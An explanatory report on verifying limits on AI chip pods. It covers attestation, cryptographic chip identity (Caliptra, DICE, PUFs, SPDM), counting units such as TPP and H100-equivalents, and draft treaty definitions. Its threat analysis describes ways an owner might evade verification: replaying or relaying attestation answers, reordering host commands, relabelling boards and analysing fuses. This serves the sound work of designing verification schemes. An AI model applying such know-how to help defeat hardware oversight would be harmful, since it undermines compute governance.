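# Counting connected AI chips: device identity, attestation, tamper detection and chip replacement in a fixed pod

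## Background: AI chips, pods and remote attestation

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) from NVIDIA or a tensor processing unit (TPU) from Google. Developers of the largest models connect thousands of these chips with fast links so that they can work on one model together. Some proposals for governing AI would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in a small, fixed group, called a pod. An owner of many pods could then not easily combine them into one large training cluster.

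Such a limit is of little use if only the owner can check it. An outsider has to find out which chips a pod holds, whether they are linked to any chip outside the pod, and whether anyone has tampered with the hardware. Chips also fail, so the outsider needs a way to accept a replacement without letting in an extra chip. Remote attestation, an existing security technique, can do part of this work. A device signs a statement about its own identity and state, and someone at a distance checks it.

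### Why training joins many chips

No single chip can train a frontier model in a reasonable time, so developers split the work across many chips. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a survey of large-scale chip hardware, describes the two usual ways to do this. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. In model parallelism, each chip holds a different piece of the model. With either method, the chips must exchange data regularly. Training usually requires an "all-reduce", an operation that collects partial results from every node and sends the updated data back to all of them. A chip that has to wait for this operation sits idle.

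The speed of the links therefore directly affects how long a training run takes. The survey includes a performance model of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. In the model, raising the bandwidth of the links inside each node from 900 gigabytes per second to 2 terabytes per second cut the theoretical training time by 36.9 per cent. This calculation assumes nodes of 256 GPUs, far larger than the usual eight-GPU server.

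Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe two training runs. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and its engineers chose how to split the work according to the bandwidth and delay between GPUs. Export controls prevented the Chinese company DeepSeek from buying H100s, so it trained its V3 model over 56 days on 2,048 H800s, which have about half the bandwidth on their fastest links. Its engineers carefully overlapped communication with computation. Good engineering can evidently make up for a halving of bandwidth, so a pod limit has to rely on a much larger drop in bandwidth.

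### How bandwidth falls with distance

Interconnect is the general name for the links that carry data between AI chips. Petrie and Aarne give approximate figures for three H100 data paths: to the chip's own memory, to nearby chips over NVLink (NVIDIA's proprietary link), and over PCIe, the general-purpose bus that carries data out to the wider network.

| Path from an H100 | Approximate bandwidth | Share of memory bandwidth |
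|---|---|---|
| Its own high-bandwidth memory | 3 TB/s | 1 |
| Other GPUs over NVLink | 900 GB/s | about 1/3 |
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 GB/s | about 1/23 |

A transfer that takes one second from memory would take a little over three seconds across NVLink and about 23 seconds across PCIe. Bandwidth rises with each generation of chips, but the drop from memory to NVLink to PCIe has physical causes. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) points out that data can leave a chip only along its edge, the "shoreline", and that connections to memory already occupy much of it. At these speeds, copper links also need more energy to reach farther. Networks such as InfiniBand, which run between racks, connect far more devices at much lower bandwidth per GPU.

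NVIDIA's NVL72 is a commercial pod with 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. NVLink switches in separate trays connect every GPU to all the others. Three slower networks lead out of the rack. According to Petrie and Aarne, a backend network connects it to other racks, a frontend network reaches the internet and stored data, and a management network lets operators monitor the machines. Anyone certifying that such a rack exchanges little data with the outside has to account for all three.

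Pods could grow beyond 72 GPUs. The optical links described in *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* would allow pods of more than 1,152, so a rule written for today's racks could soon be out of date.

### Where the fixed set comes from

The proposal goes back to *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (WR-A3056-1), a working paper by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and five colleagues that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published on 18 January 2024. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, introduces two mechanisms that could limit the uses of high-performance chips designed in the United States. The researchers' immediate concern was export control, and their subtitle refers to technical solutions that would exempt products from two American control categories.

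*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fuller account of the idea used here. The report grew out of a workshop in August 2024 and shares its second author with the RAND paper. It describes a "fixed set", an integrated pod of AI chips in which each chip is authorised in advance to interconnect only with the others. Bandwidth to anything outside the pod is very low. The chips test for unauthorised changes, such as modified firmware or an additional chip, and stop working if they find any. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an alternative, the adjustable cap, which limits how many chips may interconnect without fixing which ones. An authorised party can raise or lower this cap after sale.

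*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a pod limit should make large training runs take something like 100 times longer than on the same GPUs with fast links throughout. It suggests that pods on the order of a hundred chips might suffice, since training typically spreads over thousands. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that the slowdown would probably not last, because methods for training over slow links keep improving. This disagreement is about how effective a pod limit would be and does not affect how hard a pod is to verify.

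The workshop report acknowledges that much was still missing for verification. Its open questions include how to securely identify different kinds of devices and combine their individual proofs into one architecture, how to remotely attest the integrity of a fixed set of devices and detect tampering with it, and whether the list of permitted chips can be updated securely so that an operator can replace broken hardware. The last question matters in practice because, according to the same report, chips and networking equipment in large clusters fail at a significant rate.

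In the same month as RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, proposed that every high-performance data-centre AI chip should carry a hardened security module. The module would be a general platform for running different governance mechanisms. As a feasible next step, CNAS recommended making chips tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find.

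### Who takes part

Any scheme for checking a pod involves four parties. The owner, or prover, holds the chips and makes a claim about them. The verifier checks the claim. The chip maker records each chip's identity, normally at the factory, so that others can later recognise that chip's signatures. This step is called enrolment. An authority, which might be a national regulator or a treaty body, approves the permitted-chip list, the signed and numbered list of the chip identities allowed in one pod.

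Attestation engineers divide the roles slightly differently. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call the device that produces evidence the "attester". A "verifier" appraises the evidence, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide, for example, whether to admit the device to a network. An "endorser", typically the manufacturer, vouches for what the device cannot show about itself. The permitted-chip list would be part of the "appraisal policy", the rules that the verifier applies to the evidence.

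In a pod scheme, the attester is a chip, while the prover is the company or state that owns the chip, powers it, runs its host computer and controls the network that carries the verifier's questions. Attestation in commercial cloud computing mainly reassures customers who rent a machine and do not want its operator to read their data. A pod scheme has to guard against cheating by the chip's owner, who has years of physical access to the hardware. Petrie and Aarne note that, as of their April 2025 report, NVIDIA did not claim that its attestation-based protection could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

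### Covert and overt adversaries

The defences needed against an owner who breaks the rules depend on whether the owner cares about getting caught. Petrie and Aarne use "covert adversary" for an owner who cheats only if the cheating is likely to stay hidden, and "overt adversary" for one who is willing to break the rules openly.

In domestic regulation, adversaries are mostly covert. A company that cheats its own government risks whistleblowers, so it can involve only a few trusted employees. If inspectors visit at random, it can alter only as many chips as it could plausibly report as lost. Serious fraud is still possible. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass tests they should have failed. A state that secretly violates a treaty is also a covert adversary, but it has better tools and perhaps hundreds of specialists.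 It may also have helped design the verification hardware, which would give it a chance to plant a weakness.

An overt adversary, such as a state that renounces its commitments, doesn't need to hide its work, so it could assign thousands of experts to attack the chips it already has. Once they find a software flaw, they could exploit it across the whole fleet. Physical attacks are harder to scale because each chip takes time and equipment, and some attempts will fail.

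Tamper-evident hardware can be enough against a covert adversary, provided that inspectors examine it. Against an overt adversary, evidence of tampering comes too late to be useful, so the hardware must be tamper-responsive, which means that detecting interference triggers an action such as erasing keys or permanently disabling the chip. A verified count of chips, on its own, is a defence against covert cheating. A limit that is meant to hold even after the owner abandons the agreement requires far more secure hardware, and Petrie and Aarne think that nation-state attackers could probably compromise even the best secure enclosures now available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

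### The cryptography in brief

A **key pair** consists of two mathematically related numbers. The private key stays inside the device, and the public key can go to anyone. With its private key *sk* the device computes a **signature** on a message *m*:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

Anyone who has the public key *pk* can then compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns "true" only if someone holding *sk* signed exactly that message. Changing a single character of *m* makes the check fail. No known method lets an attacker compute *sk* from *pk* on existing computers, so an attacker would rather steal the private key from the hardware.

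A **hash** function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length that serves as a fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the certificates of BlueField-3, a processor for data-centre networks. They contain a 384-bit hash of the hardware configuration and the first piece of changeable firmware, and a second hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. (Firmware is the low-level software that operates a device.) A verifier who knows the expected hash can detect altered firmware without reading it. Attestation engineers call such a hash a measurement.

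A valid signature does not by itself show whose key made it, so the verifier also checks a certificate, which is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain device. The key that signed the certificate may need its own certificate, and so on, forming a **certificate chain** that ends at a root key. The verifier obtained this root key from the maker beforehand and accepts it without further proof. A verifier that stores one root key can recognise millions of chips, but whoever controls that key can create identities for chips that do not exist.

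A signature also stays valid after it is made, so an owner could record a chip's signed answer, alter the chip, and replay the recording at a later check. To prevent this, the verifier sends a random challenge, called a **nonce**, that it uses only once, and the chip must include the nonce in what it signs. A replayed answer fails because it contains an old nonce. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a working system of this kind, in which validators issue a fresh nonce in every round and reject any answer that does not contain it.

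Attestation depends on a small part of the device that the verifier has to trust, called the **root of trust**, which holds a secret key and unchangeable code. Birkholz and colleagues explain how trust spreads from there as a device starts up. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the program that starts next. The bootloader then measures the operating system's core before handing over to it. Each layer thus measures the one above, and the design must prevent a layer from altering the report about itself. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so attestation works only if the verifier believes the manufacturer, which vouches for that layer.

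### One attestation, step by step

NVIDIA's H100 is an example of how the parts of remote attestation work together. A user of NVIDIA's developer forum described the sequence in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, and most of the detail about the verifier's side comes from NVIDIA's documentation.

1. The verifier generates a nonce *n* and sends it to the computer that hosts the GPU.
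2. Software on that computer passes the request to the GPU's driver, and the driver asks a management processor on the GPU for signed measurements.
3. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and the measurements *M*, together with a signature. In simplified form, *s* = Sign(*sk*, Hash(*n*, *M*)). The host also hands over the GPU's certificate chain.
4. The verifier checks each certificate up to the root it already trusts. It also asks whether the maker has revoked any of them. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes an online service that gives the current status of its device identity certificates.
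5. With the public key from the GPU's certificate, the verifier checks the signature on the report and confirms that the report contains *n*.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for genuine firmware and drivers. NVIDIA publishes these in signed form, and NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* calls them "golden" measurements.
7. The verifier decides. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what the formal result contains, including the nonce and a single overall value, true or false.

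Attestation can fail at any of the checks. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists an invalid certificate chain and a mismatched nonce among the causes, and recommends trying another driver version for some of them. Some failures will therefore be ordinary faults, and a verifier who treats every failure as proof of cheating will accuse honest owners.

The host computer, which belongs to the owner, carries the messages in both directions. It can delay or drop them, but it cannot change the report without invalidating the signature. The rest of the system is harder for outsiders to assess. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent study of NVIDIA's confidential computing (the protected mode in which these attestations are mostly used), found that the contents of commands from driver to GPU were encrypted but most of the accompanying data was not, so an attacker on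 the host could reorder, repeat or omit commands. This is different from forging a chip's identity. The study's broader criticism is that the design is proprietary and has no public specifications, which prevents thorough checking. This will matter more to a government that distrusts the chip maker's home country than to a cloud customer. NVIDIA also offers to perform the whole verification as a cloud service, which is convenient but makes one company both chip maker and verifier, two of the four parties.

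Attestation matters only if something valuable depends on the result. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a system in which a machine receives the key to its encrypted disk only after it passes attestation, and goes offline immediately if it fails. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a similar arrangement on newer hardware, where the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. It also reports that NVLink traffic between GPUs is encrypted on multi-GPU systems. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne could say only that NVIDIA had suggested this encryption might be possible.

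A result of "true" means that a key certified by NVIDIA signed a fresh report of approved firmware. For a pod, the verifier must also compare the chip's identity with the permitted-chip list, because a genuine GPU from another pod would pass all seven steps. The verifier still can't tell where the chip was, because the nonce only establishes when it answered. A host computer can forward the challenge to a listed chip in another building and return a valid reply.

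## What counts as one chip, and when two chips are connected

A rule that allows 72 chips in a pod is unclear unless it defines a chip, and the chip maker's own definition can change. Each of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs contains two dies, which are separate pieces of silicon, inside one package, the sealed part that goes onto a circuit board. NVIDIA had counted each package as one GPU, but in March 2025 it announced that it would count each die instead, starting with the next generation, Rubin. According to the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, the first Rubin rack would therefore be called NVL144, although it would hold 72 packages, the same number as the NVL72. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) compared the existing rack's 72 GPUs with the next one's 144, but the doubling came entirely from the change in counting.

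Sales growth also depends on whether packages or dies are counted. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) reports that the four largest cloud companies bought 1.3 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, in 2024. By March 2025 they had bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages, containing 3.6 million dies. A Hopper GPU has one die, so purchases rose by 38 per cent in packages and 177 per cent in dies.

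### Hard cases for "one chip"

Virtual GPUs can inflate a count. A cloud company can split one large GPU into several virtual ones, each with its own share of the processor and memory, and rent them to different customers. Software on the machine may then list several devices where an inspector who opened the case would find one. The operator can undo the split at any time, so a count for governance should ignore the split.

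A wafer-scale processor causes the opposite problem. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many dies, but a wafer-scale processor uses nearly the whole wafer as one die. It counts as one chip whether the rule counts dies or packages, yet it can do the work of many ordinary GPUs. The rule has to measure computing power instead.

A spare chip that is switched off does no computing, but its owner could switch it on at any time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a strict rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, would count broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working until an international body certifies their destruction. This would stop owners from declaring good chips broken and keeping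 them. But a pod with 64 working chips and four dead ones would count as 68 until the dead ones were certified destroyed, making it harder for an owner to replace failed chips under a fixed limit.

A technician can move a die or a package to a new board. If an inspector identifies chips by the serial number printed on the board, the same silicon can be counted twice, or the owner can report the old board as scrap while the silicon keeps working elsewhere. The draft treaty would prohibit salvaging or reselling components without authorisation. An identity key inside the silicon would be more reliable than a label because it would move with the die.

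The package is probably the most practical unit for an inspector, because it is a physical object that someone can find and its owner cannot multiply it with software. But the number of packages does not measure what a pod can do.

### Total processing performance

When American export officials replaced an older formula for rating computers, they considered counting the processors in each machine, or adding memory or interconnect bandwidth to the formula. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records that all the alternatives either raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from vendors. The officials chose a measure based on the rate of 64-bit arithmetic.

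Today's rules for AI chips use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, gave this formula in August 2026:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a neural network requires. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

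For an H100, the calculation starts from its peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That rate already counts multiplications and additions separately, so MacTOPS is half of it, or 494.5:

TPP = 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

Multiplying by the bit length makes chips with different number formats comparable. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. If a chip supports several formats, its highest score counts. Manufacturers sometimes advertise a faster rate for "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip zeros, but the rules use the rate for ordinary, dense data.

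A score of 4,800 puts a data-centre chip in the most strictly controlled class, and the H100 scores more than three times that. A score of 1,600 is enough if the chip also has a high "performance density", which is its TPP divided by the area of its advanced logic dies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that officials may have added the density test because they worried that Chinese companies would train large models on larger numbers of weaker chips, each scoring below 4,800.

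TPP resolves most of the hard cases above. Partitioning a GPU or switching it off does not change the chip's peak rate. The TPP of a wafer-scale processor includes every processing unit it contains, and for a package with two dies, the exporter adds the dies together. As CSET explains, the exporter must calculate TPP at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board, so a company cannot escape the threshold by mounting several weaker chips on one board. The rule is therefore a clear way to measure computing power but an odd way to count chips, since a board with four separately packaged chips can be one controlled item.

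The measure is a theoretical peak, and real workloads run below it. CSET notes that makers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging, so a bare die may score higher than the finished product.

TPP also does not measure the links between chips. The original October 2022 controls included a limit on interconnect speed, and NVIDIA designed chips for China that stayed below it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to CSET, BIS dropped the interconnect limit because it believed that the chips with slower links could train AI models nearly as well.

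### H100-equivalents

The MIRI draft uses a more intuitive unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100. A chip's capacity in H100-equivalents is its TPP divided by 15,824.

Scher and colleagues also express the unit as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The two versions agree for an H100 but can differ for other chips. Suppose a chip matches the H100 at 16 bits and performs 6,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Its TPP is 24,000, so it counts as about 1.5 H100-equivalents by TPP but exactly 1 by its 16-bit rate. The draft adds up TPP when it totals a cluster, so it would count this chip as about 1.5. An owner who trains only in 16-bit formats could reasonably object, because the chip is no faster than an H100 in those formats.

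Whether a limit applies can depend on the choice of unit. Suppose two pods contain 64 chips each. Pod A contains H100s, and Pod B contains chips with a TPP of 1,600, the lowest at which the American thresholds can apply.

| | Pod A | Pod B |
|---|---|---|
| Physical chips | 64 | 64 |
| TPP per chip | 15,824 | 1,600 |
| Total TPP | 1,012,736 | 102,400 |
| H100-equivalents | 64 | about 6.5 |

At peak rates, Pod A does as much computation in one day as Pod B does in almost ten. A limit of 64 chips applies equally to both, although matching Pod A would take more than 630 of Pod B's chips. The MIRI draft instead sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents, which is far below Pod A's capacity and well above Pod B's.

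Pod B might still fall under the draft treaty because of its memory. The treaty covers a cluster that exceeds either the computing capacity or the memory of 16 H100s, which have 1,280 GB in total. Pod B exceeds the memory limit if each of its chips has more than 20 GB, a quarter of what an H100 has. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to prevent illicit training spread over many small clusters.

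A verifier can combine the two kinds of unit by identifying each physical chip and its model, looking up the model's TPP, and adding up the results. A count of devices alone would be enough only if every pod used the same model.

### When two chips are connected

Two chips should count as connected even if the link between them passes through a switch. In an NVL72 rack, every GPU reaches the others through switches, so all 72 would count as unconnected under the simplest test, which requires a direct cable or circuit-board trace between two chips.

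Counting any path through switches as a connection is too broad. A GPU can send data over PCIe to its host computer, and from there to the internet, so nearly every AI chip in the world has some path to every other. Such paths are also hard to trace. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a switch or network card receives information only about the devices plugged directly into it. A server's main processor can detect its own network interfaces but may have no information about the layout of the whole cluster. A verifier therefore has to combine reports from many devices to establish whether a path exists. Cluster-management software already collects such information for operators, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that it could be mandated without making circumvention easy.

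A bandwidth threshold is more useful because it ignores paths too slow to matter for training. The MIRI draft sets one at 25 gigabits per second, which Scher and colleagues chose because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Chip makers usually count in eight-bit bytes, which makes the threshold about 3 gigabytes per second. A single H100's NVLink bandwidth is nearly 290 times that.

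Anyone who writes such a threshold has to specify what it measures. SemiAnalysis notes that NVIDIA quotes the bandwidth of its fifth-generation NVLink as 1.8 terabytes per second, which adds together 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. Network engineers normally quote one direction only. A limit of one terabyte per second would forbid this link if both directions count and allow it if only one does. The threshold might also apply to each link, each chip or the whole group. The MIRI draft adds up the bandwidth between separate server cases, so 30 servers with ordinary one-gigabit connections could together exceed its limit. O'Gara and colleagues mention another option, capping the total bandwidth between chips instead of the number of chips.

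### Proximity and the legal definition of a supercomputer

Physical proximity is easier to inspect than bandwidth, and American export law uses it to define a supercomputer. As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security defined one as a computing system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) That volume equals 400 racks, each four feet square and six and a half feet high, covering 6,400 square feet of floor. It may include the empty space between racks and extend over adjacent floors.

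To count as a supercomputer under this definition, equipment that is close together must also form a "system", which the same regulations define as parts that operate together to perform a function. Two tenants' separate machines in the same hall would not necessarily count as one supercomputer.

The definition counts only 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, which suits AI chips poorly. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) finds that most AI accelerators run trained models best with 8-bit integers or 16-bit floating-point numbers. A cluster that was very fast in those formats but slow in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic could stay below both thresholds.

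Distance also limits training less than it used to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that many data centres will be able to act as one as methods for training over slow links improve. An owner could then place equipment farther apart and still use it for one training run.

### How the MIRI draft defines a cluster

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, chips form a "networked cluster" if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their server cases exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them to perform workloads together. A cluster above 16 H100-equivalents is a "covered chip cluster", and its owner must keep it in a declared, monitored facility.

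The draft's examples include an NVL72 system and three eight-GPU H100 servers in the same building. The three servers count as one cluster of 24 H100s whether or not a cable joins them. Two such servers would contain exactly 16 and fall just outside the definition. The definition is deliberately broad, which makes sense for a treaty whose inspectors worry about what an owner could connect after they leave. The test of whether chips work together covers distant sites with slow links, but an inspector cannot apply it by looking at the cables, because it depends on what the chips are doing.

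Scher and colleagues based the limit of 16 on a calculation of training time, assuming that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and achieve half their peak rate. Sixteen H100s would then take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the draft's threshold for monitoring, and two years to perform 10²⁴, its threshold for banning training. A lower limit would give more protection but be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find and that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They describe their numbers as best guesses and suggest that the limit might have to fall to 8.

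### The configuration of a pod

For a fixed pod, the verifier needs to know how the chips are joined, not only that they are in the same building, because an owner may lawfully keep many pods in one hall. The MIRI draft partly meets this need by requiring each state to submit a register of its covered clusters and update it at least every 90 days. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and their interconnects. It does not list firmware, although firmware can control which of a chip's links are active and how fast they run.

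The **configuration** of a pod therefore specifies which chips it contains, which firmware they run, which links join them to each other and to anything outside, and what bandwidth each link has. Swapping a chip, installing new firmware, plugging in a cable or raising a link's bandwidth changes the configuration, even if the number of chips stays at 64.

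## How chips from different makers prove which chip they are

A verifier can use a list of a pod's chips only if each entry corresponds to one physical chip, so each chip needs a secret that no other chip holds. The chip derives its key pair from this secret, and the public key goes on the list.

Chip makers implement this method differently, and many of the details are proprietary. Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, is the easiest to follow because anyone can read its specification and source code. It began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. The CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project, now hosts the code.

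### One identity from the factory to the data centre

In version 2.0 of the Caliptra specification, CHIPS Alliance (2025) describes how a chip acquires its identity and uses it:

1. During manufacture, a random-number generator inside the chip produces a 512-bit number. Factory equipment burns it into fuses, tiny elements that can change state only once. The fuses hold the chip's secret in scrambled form, and only the Caliptra hardware has the key to unscramble it.
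2. When the chip starts, it derives a key pair from the secret. This pair is the chip's factory identity, which the specification calls the IDevID. The private key never leaves the Caliptra hardware.
3. The chip outputs a certificate request containing its public key. Factory equipment passes the request to the maker's signing system, which issues a certificate for that key. This is the enrolment step.
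4. After delivery, the buyer can burn a random number of its own, up to 256 bits long, into spare fuses. At the next start, the chip derives a second key pair from the factory secret and the buyer's number together. This is the owner identity, or LDevID.
5. In use, a verifier sends a challenge. The chip signs its answer and supplies the certificates that lead from the signing key back to the maker.

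The specification also allows the maker to generate the secret outside the chip and copy it in. O'Gara and colleagues consider this less secure, because the equipment that generated the secret has to delete its own copy. They also recommend a registry of public keys, so that a verifier can check a chip's statements against a record of who owns it.

The factory certificate doesn't expire until the year 9999, so a maker that stops trusting a chip has to revoke its certificate. CHIPS Alliance recommends an online service where verifiers can check for revocations. The certificate's serial number comes from a hash of the public key. If two chips with the same secret were both enrolled, their certificates would have the same serial number, and a registry could catch the duplicate.

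Because of the buyer's number in step 4, someone who stole the factory secret before delivery could compute the factory identity but not the owner identity. The buyer still has to register the new key carefully, because the thief could use the stolen factory identity to vouch for a forged key. In a pod scheme the owner is the party under suspicion, so an inspector would need to supervise this step and record the new public key. Caliptra has no general service for revoking owner identities. CHIPS Alliance suggests that each owner keep an allowlist instead, and a permitted-chip list could serve the same purpose.

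This adds little to the cost of a chip. Caliptra occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre and produces its chain of keys and certificates in less than 200 milliseconds at startup.

### How DICE ties a key to the firmware

Caliptra derives its keys using the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a method also used outside data centres. Android's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes its adoption in Google's mobile operating system. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware security specifications, sets out the standard in *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024).

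When a device resets, the DICE code runs before any other firmware. It computes a hash of the first firmware that will run after it and combines this hash with the device secret. It then blocks access to the secret, erases any traces from memory and passes the combined value to the firmware. The standard gives two ways to compute this value:

CDI = H(UDS ‖ H(FMC))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

CDI is the compound device identifier, from which the device derives its next key. UDS is the unique device secret, FMC is the first measured code, and H is a hash function. The sign ‖ means the two values are joined end to end. HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key, which here is the UDS. Manufacturers may use either formula, but the second protects the UDS better.

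Suppose chip 1 has secret U₁ and chip 2 has secret U₂, and each can run firmware A or a modified version, B.

| Chip | Firmware | Value passed to the firmware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | HMAC(U₁, H(A)) |
| 1 | B | HMAC(U₁, H(B)) |
| 2 | A | HMAC(U₂, H(A)) |

All three values differ because the two chips have different secrets and firmware A and B have different hashes, even if only one bit of the firmware differs. Firmware B cannot compute the value in the first row because that requires U₁, and the hardware blocked access to U₁ before B started. Malware that replaces firmware A therefore cannot sign with A's key.

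A legitimate security patch also changes the key, so a verifier that counted chips by their firmware keys would count updated chips as new ones. Caliptra avoids this by deriving the factory identity from the secret alone and adding the other inputs in stages, with each key signing the certificate for the next.

| Key | What the chip adds | When the key changes |
|---|---|---|
| Factory identity | The device secret | Never |
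| Owner identity | The buyer's random number | When the buyer burns more fuses |
| First firmware key | The firmware's hash, the debug settings and the owner's firmware-signing key | When any of these changes |
| Runtime firmware key | The hash of the firmware that runs afterwards | When that firmware or anything above changes |

A permitted-chip list should therefore contain one of the first two keys. The verifier can follow the certificates down to the firmware keys to find out what the chip is running. If the owner unlocks debugging, which can expose the chip's internal data, the first firmware key changes and its certificate records the new setting.

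However, the DICE code does not measure itself. The standard permits DICE code that the manufacturer can update, and an update should leave the CDI unchanged. A manufacturer could therefore change the code that reads the secret without changing any key that a verifier sees.

### Identity from manufacturing variation

A chip can also derive its secret from random variations in its own circuits, which it measures with a physically unclonable function (PUF). One common type uses SRAM, a fast memory found on most processors. When an SRAM cell powers on, it settles at 0 or 1, and tiny differences between its transistors usually push it to the same value each time. The starting values of 256 cells form a 256-bit response.

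No two readings of a chip are quite the same, because noise and temperature change some of the bits. Suppose they change 10 per cent of a 256-bit reading, or about 26 bits. If the variation between chips is perfectly random, two different chips agree on each bit half the time, so their readings differ in about 128 bits. These figures are assumed, and a real design needs measurements across temperatures and years of use.

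The verifier compares a new reading with the one from enrolment and accepts the chip if at most *t* bits differ. If the bits are independent, the chance of accepting the wrong chip is

P = (1 / 2²⁵⁶) × [C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, *t*)]

where C(256, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits out of 256. The choice of *t* is a compromise between rejecting genuine chips and accepting wrong ones.

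| Largest accepted difference, *t* | Chance of rejecting the right chip | Chance of accepting a particular wrong chip |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1 in 560 | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 64 bits | 1 in 660 billion | 1 in 4 million billion |
| 90 bits | Less than 1 in 10²⁷ | 1 in 850,000 |

A threshold of 64 works well under these assumptions. A million chips form about 500 billion pairs, and the chance that even one pair is close enough to confuse is about 1 in 8,000. With a threshold of 90, a verifier comparing one reading with a register of a million other chips would find about one false match on average.

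Real cells are not perfectly random. If each cell has a 60 per cent chance of starting at 1, two chips differ in only 48 per cent of their bits. This bias makes a false match at a threshold of 64 about 140 times more likely, although false matches remain very rare.

An approximate match is enough to recognise a chip, but a cryptographic key has to be exactly the same every time. At enrolment, the chip stores extra data that lets it correct errors in later readings. It then hashes the corrected response to produce its key. The extra data may reveal something about the response, so a strong key must be derived from more cells than it has bits.

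A chip with a PUF does not have to store its secret in fuses, where an attacker might find it. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a draft of the next version of the specification, lists fuse analysis as an expert attack and recommends shielding the fuses. But an outsider still needs a certificate from the maker to recognise a PUF key. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an SRAM PUF does not protect the rest of the chip from tampering, unlike a PUF that measures a whole enclosure.

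### How one device authenticates another

Devices from different makers need a common protocol for exchanging certificates and challenges, and the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) provides one. The industry association DMTF maintains SPDM and published version 1.4 as *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). SPDM became an international standard with ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

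In SPDM, a "requester" authenticates a "responder". A typical exchange goes as follows:

1. GET_VERSION: the requester asks which versions of SPDM the responder supports.
2. GET_CAPABILITIES: it asks what the responder can do, such as provide certificates or report measurements.
3. NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS: the two devices agree on hash and signature algorithms.
4. GET_DIGESTS: the responder returns a hash of each certificate chain it holds. If the requester already has a chain with that hash, it can skip the next step.
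5. GET_CERTIFICATE: the requester fetches a chain and checks it up to a root key that it trusts.
6. CHALLENGE: the requester sends a nonce, and the responder signs its answer with the private key that belongs to the certificate.
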